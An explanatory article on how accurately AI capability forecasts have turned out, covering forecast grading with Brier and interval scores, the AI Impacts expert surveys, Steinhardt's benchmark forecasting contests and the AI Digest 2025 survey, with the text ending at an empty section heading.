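# Forecasting when AI will gain general reasoning abilities: how predictable are capability jumps in open-ended work?

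## What does it mean to forecast a reasoning breakthrough, and how is a forecast graded?

AI forecasting means estimating in advance what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Survey teams, research institutes, prediction sites and individual researchers all publish such estimates, and some later grade their own. Uneven progress makes forecasting harder. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. It was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people had solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Yet in August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who scores her own predictions in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence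 (2026), knew of no wedding that an AI had planned from start to finish.

Judging whether anyone could have foreseen that pattern takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Capabilities and the tasks that reveal them

A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of success under stated conditions. Changing the conditions can change which ability is being tested. In January, Cotra predicted in Planned Obsolescence that a model would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. The prediction ruled out special training for the game and allowed only generic supporting software, since a model with a purpose-built guide to every screen would be showing a lesser ability. Cost is also a condition. In August, Cotra could not decide whether AI systems were able to organise a child's birthday party, partly because they might manage it only with more set-up and computing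 than anyone would want to pay for.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems, such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, treated as a benchmark, reached that point when several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecast of a benchmark score is therefore useful only for a short time, because the score may mean little by the time the forecast comes due.

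A checkable task has a result that a person or a program can judge right or wrong quickly and with little effort. Alpöge's proof is an extreme example. It fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step. No human could read all of it, but specialists certified it as valid the day after he announced it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). An open-ended task has no answer key, and success is a matter of judgment or becomes clear only much later. A wedding planner, for example, can stay within budget, book every vendor and still produce a bad wedding.

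Many real jobs combine results that anyone can check with results that are a matter of judgment. Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* describes a November test in which the news agency gave Meta's shopping agent, Muse, $200 and a deadline to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Anyone can check whether a parcel arrived on time, but the quality of a present is a question of taste. Muse had mixed results. Some purchases failed because retailers' websites block automated visitors, and failures of that kind are poor evidence about reasoning.

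The distinction also affects how developers build models. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones) to work through a problem in steps before it answers. When tasks are checkable, a program can assign the rewards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and gives correctness in a mathematical proof as an example of such a reward. It also describes present capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture.

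### General reasoning has no agreed test

Nobody has a test that most researchers would accept as showing general reasoning, or the closely related idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues list quite different definitions: doing most economically valuable work at human level, matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, or automating nearly all of AI research. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two descriptions sound almost alike.

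Every forecast of general reasoning therefore replaces it with a proxy, something narrower that an observer could recognise. Sometimes a critic has to supply the proxy. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that phrase more precisely before giving it a probability of around 6%. Prediction sites also have to use proxies, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes their forecast dates earlier, since a narrower goal is easier to meet.

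A proxy can also come true without settling the original question. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The hypothesis has now been proved, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treats it as possible that the intelligence behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

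### Scores, milestones and methods

Forecasters of AI aim at three different objects, and people often credit success with one as if it were success with another.

The simplest kind of forecast is a score on a given date. Epoch AI publishes a capability index that gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. In January 2026 the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median forecast for the end of that December was 169, almost exactly what the trend implied. This kind of forecast needs past measurements and a reason to think their trend will continue.

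The date of a milestone is harder to forecast, because the forecaster must also know how much ability the milestone demands. A trend line for benchmark scores does not show which score corresponds to proving a famous conjecture, and specialists disagree widely on such points. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar award) by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less.

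Predicting a new method means predicting a way of building or training AI that changes the pace of progress. The forecaster has no past trend to extend and may not have a name for the method. A new method can also make the other two kinds of forecast badly wrong. In December 2024 Cotra registered predictions for several benchmarks, and about a week later OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from roughly 2% to roughly 24%. Cotra had underestimated progress on FrontierMath but overestimated it on nearly every other benchmark on the list.

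### Threshold crossings and trend breaks

A capability jump is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier pace of progress. Two different processes produce such jumps, as the invented scores below illustrate.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| The same trend, seen only as pass or fail at 55 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
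| Trend break | 20 | 30 | 40 | 65 | 90 |
| One-off gain | 20 | 30 | 40 | 65 | 75 |

The steady series keeps its usual pace in year 5, but an observer who sees only passes and failures will report a breakthrough. This is a threshold crossing, in which a task goes from failed to solved while the underlying trend stays steady. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, here from 10 points a year to 25. Trend breaks are hard to recognise when they happen, as the last row shows. It is identical to the row above up to year 4, and its return to the old pace is visible only in year 5.

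Long tasks make threshold crossings especially sharp. Suppose a project has 50 steps, one uncorrected mistake ruins it, and a model's error rate per step halves every year, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The chance of finishing the project is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 50th power, so it rises from practically zero to 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53%. Somebody tracking errors per step would have seen this rise coming, but somebody who only tried the project once a year would probably have seen it fail in each of the first three years. Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones with little warning. Part of the dispute over such abilities is whether the models change suddenly or the way they are measured makes gradual progress look sudden.

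### When a milestone comes due

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Even for a mathematical proof, which should be easy to grade, the date can depend on these rules. Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026, and the checkers confirmed it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Criteria based on the announcement or the checkers' confirmation would therefore date the proof to 2026, while criteria based on the Clay rules would date it to late 2028 at the earliest.

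A forecast's grade can depend on how the question is worded. On the prediction site Manifold, the question *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* counts only a peer-reviewed paper or an official Clay acceptance, either of which must show that an AI system generated the proof. A participant who chose 2026 could be marked wrong if an AI produced a valid proof that year but a journal published it later. The requirement that an AI generate the proof can also be hard to apply. Alpöge has described steering the search towards certain avenues while Claude developed the arguments and far surpassed him by the end. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the institute asked its panel when AI would help solve such a problem, a looser wording that Alpöge's proof easily fits.

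A milestone that seems clear can turn out to be ambiguous, even to the person who wrote it. In January Cotra estimated about a 20% chance that by the end of the year an AI would write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra announced that the milestone had been met. Several readers objected that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but the wording mentioned a paper, so the verdict became "ambiguous", though met in spirit.

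Tighter wording helps only up to a point. Criteria for open-ended work often have to name a judge. Cotra's test for short films, for example, was whether she herself could easily tell an AI's film from the sort that festivals accept. Such a test stays close to what people care about, but it relies on one person's judgment. Rules that anyone could apply tend to favor tasks that are simple to specify, and Cotra has pointed out that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. A list of well-specified milestones will therefore tend to overstate progress on work in general.

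### Calibration and the Brier score

Once a forecast has resolved, the usual grade for a probability is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 80% would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A score can also depend on how a disputed word is interpreted. Cotra's 20% prediction about the journal paper scores 0.04 if the milestone was missed and 0.64 if it was met.

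Because errors are squared, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects an average score of 0.21. Reporting 100% raises that to 0.30, because the event is expected not to happen three times in ten, and each of those misses scores a full point.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About four in five of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% should happen, which is why Cotra, having put 80% on each of five tasks, wrote that she expected to get four right. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If half of all events on a list occur, a forecaster who gives each one 50% is perfectly calibrated but hasn't separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. Another who correctly sorts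 the same events into 80% and 20% groups is equally well calibrated and more informative. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both qualities, so the second forecaster averages 0.16 and the first 0.25.

A score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* remarks that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so a fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions. For a sense of scale, *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people who predicted unusually accurately in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

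Forecasts of quantities and dates should give a range. A forecaster might predict a benchmark score with a median of 72 and an 80% interval from 60 to 85, meaning a 10% chance that the score is below 60 and a 10% chance that it is above 85. Over many such forecasts, the result should fall above the median about half the time and inside the interval about 80% of the time. Anyone can capture the result by making the interval wide enough, so a common grading rule, the interval score, penalizes width as well as misses. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside. If the benchmark score is 80, the interval from 60 to 85 gets a penalty of 25 points and a wider one from 40 to 95 gets 55. If the score is 90, the narrow interval gets 25 + 50 = 75 and the wide one still gets 55.

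### Why one hit or miss proves little

Understanding AI reports that shortly before the Riemann proof, superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. If the machine-checked proof counts, that forecast scores 0.81, which is very poor. But events to which good forecasters give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single case cannot show whether the estimate was bad.

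A small batch of forecasts is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time in the long run and another 60%. On five independent questions, the first has a 74% chance of getting at least four right, and the second still has a 34% chance. Questions about AI are rarely independent. A single new training method can let a model reach five milestones within a few months, and a forecaster who missed all five has made closer to one mistake than five.

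The choice of which predictions to grade also adds bias. *2025 in AI predictions* notes a selection effect: people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to be those who expect striking progress. Long-range predictions have the opposite problem. Yudkowsky remarked that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. By November 2026, that date was known to be too late, but if it had been too early, nobody could have known until 2035. Until the far dates arrive, the milestones that can be graded are mostly those that came sooner than expected, so forecasters as a group will seem to underestimate progress more than they do.

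## How accurate are predictions made many years ahead?

The oldest predictions about AI are free of that bias, because their dates have passed whether or not the events occurred. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. Simon made a larger error in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. For the board game Go, a prediction proved too long. After Deep Blue's win in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need another hundred years to beat people at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

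Simon's optimism was not widely shared even then. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) describes a poll in which Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show intelligence at adult human level. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) dates the poll to 1972 and reports that most respondents answered fifty years or more. Their forecast has held up much better than Simon's.

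In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Expert predictions resembled those of non-experts, and recent predictions resembled old ones that had already failed.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Collections like theirs mix careful estimates with passing remarks. A fairer test puts the same questions to many researchers at a known date, and the research group AI Impacts has done so three times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first wave, which went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and drew 352 replies. The 2022 wave went to authors at the same two conferences. The 2023 wave, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*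 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added three conferences and a journal. According to Sarma and colleagues, it was still the latest large survey of its kind in early 2026.

For each question, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year when the average reached 10% or 50%. "All tasks" in the table means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "All occupations" means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

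| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| All tasks, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It is too early to judge how accurate these forecasts are. The 10% date forecast in 2016 has passed without machines outperforming people at everything, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since it gave the event only a 10% chance of happening by then.

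Low response rates weaken expert surveys, though they may not invalidate them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. The survey team looked for signs that respondents were unusual and found nothing that would change the results much. Forecasts do differ by background, however. In a 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

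*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which some of the 2016 respondents gave new forecasts. The date by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machines moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Over the same three years, the forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier.

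### The milestones that came due

In 2016 AI Impacts asked experts to forecast 32 narrow AI milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) scored the answers about six and a half years later and judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Making all the dates 1.2 times more distant would have worsened the score to 0.25, and making them 1.2 times closer would have worsened it to 0.24, so the experts had judged the overall pace well.

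The score is weaker evidence that the experts knew which milestones AI would reach. Someone who somehow knew that AI would reach about ten of the 32, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. Levermore estimates that his rounding of the probabilities raised the experts' score by 5 to 10%. Correcting for that leaves them only slightly ahead of a forecast that gives every milestone the same chance.

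In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same list in 2023 and also found no overall bias toward early or late dates in the 2016 answers, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. He then examined the 2022 wave. The table shows some of his results, with the median date from each wave.

| Milestone | How people judge it | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached, as graded in 2023 |
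|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | Result of play | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting code in Python | Program can check | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | Game score | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | Result of play | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry | Speed and inspection | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Write a good high-school history essay | Judgment | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
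| Answer questions that have no settled answer | Judgment | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a game | Judgment | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |

The 2022 respondents did far worse. They expected an AI to master poker in 2027, although one had already done so in 2019. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also predicted the order poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did.

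Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived before the 2022 medians and none that arrived after them. The lack of late arrivals means little, because the earliest median in the 2022 wave was 2024, so no forecast could have been late in 2023. But eight of the nine milestones came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of doing so. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect at most about three such surprises among the 32 milestones.

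How easily a task's results can be checked explains little of the error in these forecasts. Code that sorts a list is easy to check, and AI could write it five years before the median forecast from 2016. Angry Birds is just as easy to check because the game keeps score, but AI progress there was slower than forecast. Two tasks that depend on human judgment, answering unsettled questions and explaining game moves, came four years early. The subject of the task explains more. Levermore found that text and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

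However, the judgment tasks that came early were short. A reader can assess an essay or an explanation in minutes, even without an answer key. The 2023 list also included the longer task of carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up to the standard of a leading conference. The median forecast was that AI would be able to do this in 19 years. The task requires choosing what to do over many steps, so early progress on essays is weak evidence of how soon AI will succeed at it.

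The largest error concerned a task whose result can be checked. Of the 39 tasks on the 2023 list, respondents expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, with a median forecast of 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in three. A strict judge could decide that this doesn't count, since the milestone required a solution "without more input from humans" and Alpöge had steered the search. Even so, the forecast was badly wrong about how near the ability was. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) noted that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it produced publishable theorems or solved such a problem.

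### Seventy years' difference from a change of wording

The predicted dates for all tasks and for all occupations differed by more than 60 years in every survey wave, even though occupations consist of tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some people may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question asked only whether automation would be feasible.

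A change of wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half for its probability by given years. In 2023, the forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. The published date combines both sets of answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that taking the median of respondents' probability curves instead of the average also changes the result a lot, though its author has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

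These effects are larger than most of the changes between survey waves. The shift from 2060 to 2047 can still be informative because the wording stayed the same, but the 2047 date itself depends partly on how the researchers asked the question.

### Specialists and superforecasters

Skilled forecasters might make better predictions than AI researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities on the same questions, argued in teams, and could then revise their answers. The two groups disagreed sharply about the distant future. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' was 3%.

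No one can grade those figures, but the participants also predicted benchmark scores for mid-2025, and the institute later published grades for those predictions. Three of the benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given AI about a 9%, 7% and 20% chance of achieving the results it did, while specialists had given it about 21%, 25% and 44%. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more, and their predictions about AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad were even further off.

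The specialists lost their advantage when all the tournament questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, were counted together, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters' skill may also not carry over fully to AI. They earned their title in tournaments on geopolitics, where their accuracy persisted for several years (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). That record shows real skill, but in a field where the next few years usually resemble the last few more closely than they have in AI.

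### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly. The panel launched in June 2025 and by November had completed three rounds, on AI progress in general, on scientific discovery, and on adoption and social effects. Participants explained their answers in writing and spent a median of 44 minutes on each round, whereas the AI Impacts survey of 2016 took 12 minutes.

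According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The average expert gives a 28% chance of slow progress and about a 50% chance of something in between.

It is doubtful that these figures are probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. That expert should answer 25% for rapid progress, despite thinking it has no chance of happening. The objection seems right.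 The average answer is a forecast of the panel's vote, though such a vote can at least settle the question, which no one can guarantee for most descriptions of general ability.

Other questions are easier to interpret because anyone will be able to check the answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in a later round predicted that leading AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025. However, this figure depends on investors' expectations and hiring as much as on AI progress.

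The Riemann proof has already settled one of the panel's long-range questions, about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts have Brier scores of 0.04 or better on it, and the least confident quarter have scores of 0.49 or worse. This is weak evidence of skill, because only a "yes" could settle the question before 2040, and that outcome favours the confident experts.

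### Which way the errors run

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Since about 2020, that has been true of language, coding and mathematics, and of benchmarks that test them. It was not true of robotics or several video games up to 2023, or of general intelligence in Simon's day. Long-range forecasts have therefore not erred consistently in one direction, so a forecaster could not correct them by making every predicted date earlier. For long open-ended work, too few forecasts have reached their target dates to show whether they tend to be too early or too late.

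### Why distant forecasts go wrong

One likely cause is that people judge how hard a task is by how badly present systems do it. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, gives the example of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." In 2016 the best programs competing for a prize barely beat chance. By 2019 AI had reached 90%, roughly the human level. Some of that gain came from flaws in the puzzles, so researchers built a harder set, and a language model scored 96% on it in 2022. The low scores in 2016 were accurate, but they came from a kind of program that researchers soon abandoned.

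Another possible cause is that respondents choose dates based on how difficult a task feels. Alexander cites "Platt's Law", which says that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years ahead, close to what Armstrong and Sotala had found. If respondents reason this way, a task that seems six years off in 2016 will still seem six years off in 2022, so its predicted date will move six years later. Between those waves, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and moving the full six years. This habit would explain how the 2016 group could look so much more accurate than the 2022 group without being more skilled.

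Vague milestones add errors that have little to do with AI. The surveys defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, which no one can observe directly. AI's failure to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2023 may show that the game is hard, or only that no leading laboratory cared enough to try. Tasks whose success is a matter of judgment also leave room for dispute. Levermore marked the history essay as not yet achieved in the same year that Alexander counted it as done.

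Long-range forecasters also lack the feedback that weather forecasters get every day. A researcher who predicts 2060 may have retired before anyone can check the answer. Only about 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so hardly anyone could have learned from an earlier mistake. In the journal version, just 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

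### Opinion polls or measuring instruments?

Defenders of the surveys can reply that they were meant only to record what researchers believe, and that nobody calibrated them to predict dates. Grace and colleagues agree with much of this. They warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and they treat the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the results. They still defend the surveys because researchers know the technology well and the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

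The reply is persuasive for the dates of general ability, which are best read as a record of opinion. It is less persuasive for the milestones, because researchers gave probabilities for specific events whose outcomes are now known. Averaging doesn't correct the milestone forecasts either. It cancels mistakes that scatter in both directions, but almost nobody in the summer of 2022 had allowed for ChatGPT, so a larger sample would have repeated the same mistake. Such surprises have less time to occur within a shorter forecast period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median one-year forecasts of scores on tests related to AI research were mostly close to the results.

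## How accurate are forecasts made about a year ahead?

Forecasts for 2025 came close on most benchmarks, but an earlier set of one-year forecasts were badly wrong. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam knowledge) and two tests of vision.

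| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The error was larger on MATH, where the best score in August 2021 was 6.9% and the forecasters expected 52% by mid-2025. A language model called Minerva nearly reached 52% by June 2022.

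The resolution date made the miss look worse. Minerva's developers published their result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Even so, the forecasters had given almost no probability to such a jump at any point in the year.

Weak incentives may have contributed, since the prize money came to about $20 per person for each benchmark and year. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a 2026 MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record on AI questions, and put no limit on its width. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

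A better explanation is that the forecasters read too much into a low score. In mid-2021 researchers had tried very few language models on MATH, so 7% was weak evidence of what a larger model with more mathematical training could do. There was also a precedent for a fast rise in LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

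### The second year

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023, and those from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Hypermind, with the actual results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU by a wide margin for the second year running. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated was already achievable by combining the methods of two existing models.

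*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes a one-hour exercise in which a research group looked up the relevant facts, made forecasts, discussed them and revised them. For the MATH benchmark, the group also listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better ways of prompting a model to reason in steps, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened, but the group had forgotten that developers would train the next models on more data as well as making them larger.

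Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill, as Steinhardt acknowledges. But in the failures he describes, the forecasters all started from an outdated picture of what AI could do. In the first round of the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they answered. By the start of 2025 the record was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question that Barnett (2021) posted.

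Short-range forecasts have not always been too cautious. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. They could also give 80% intervals, and the last column of the table shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

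| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
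| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On RE-Bench, the code the model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. All five benchmarks consist of tasks whose results can be checked.

The intervals contained the actual result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. This is much better than Hypermind's forecasters did in 2022, but five related benchmarks in a single year are a small sample.

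Forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI identifies two likely mistakes from respondents' written reasons. Some respondents relied on a feeling that the problems were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some pointed out that companies train their models with this benchmark in mind, and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle range. Both arguments were reasonable, but the score reached only 81%. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall, because the models Epoch AI has tested have together solved 87% of the problems.

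### Starting scores that changed during the survey

FrontierMath scores jumped from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's o3 while the survey was open, which makes the forecast for that benchmark look better than it was. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered after. The combined median was within a point of the result because it fell between the two.

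The leaderboard figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about a third of respondents answered before o3 and the rest after. A different mix would have changed the median even if respondents' skill had stayed the same.

Other starting scores were also unreliable:

- The 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result, gave o3 at most 18.7%.
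- OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but that was the best of five attempts, and the survey counted only first attempts.
- The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. They did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%.
- The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores came from different tests.

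Some of these problems made the forecasters look less accurate. With the correct starting score, many of them would probably have made higher forecasts for Cybench and come closer to the result. But the problems also mean that the near-perfect figure for FrontierMath is partly luck and that the OSWorld error is hard to interpret.

### Who the forecasters were

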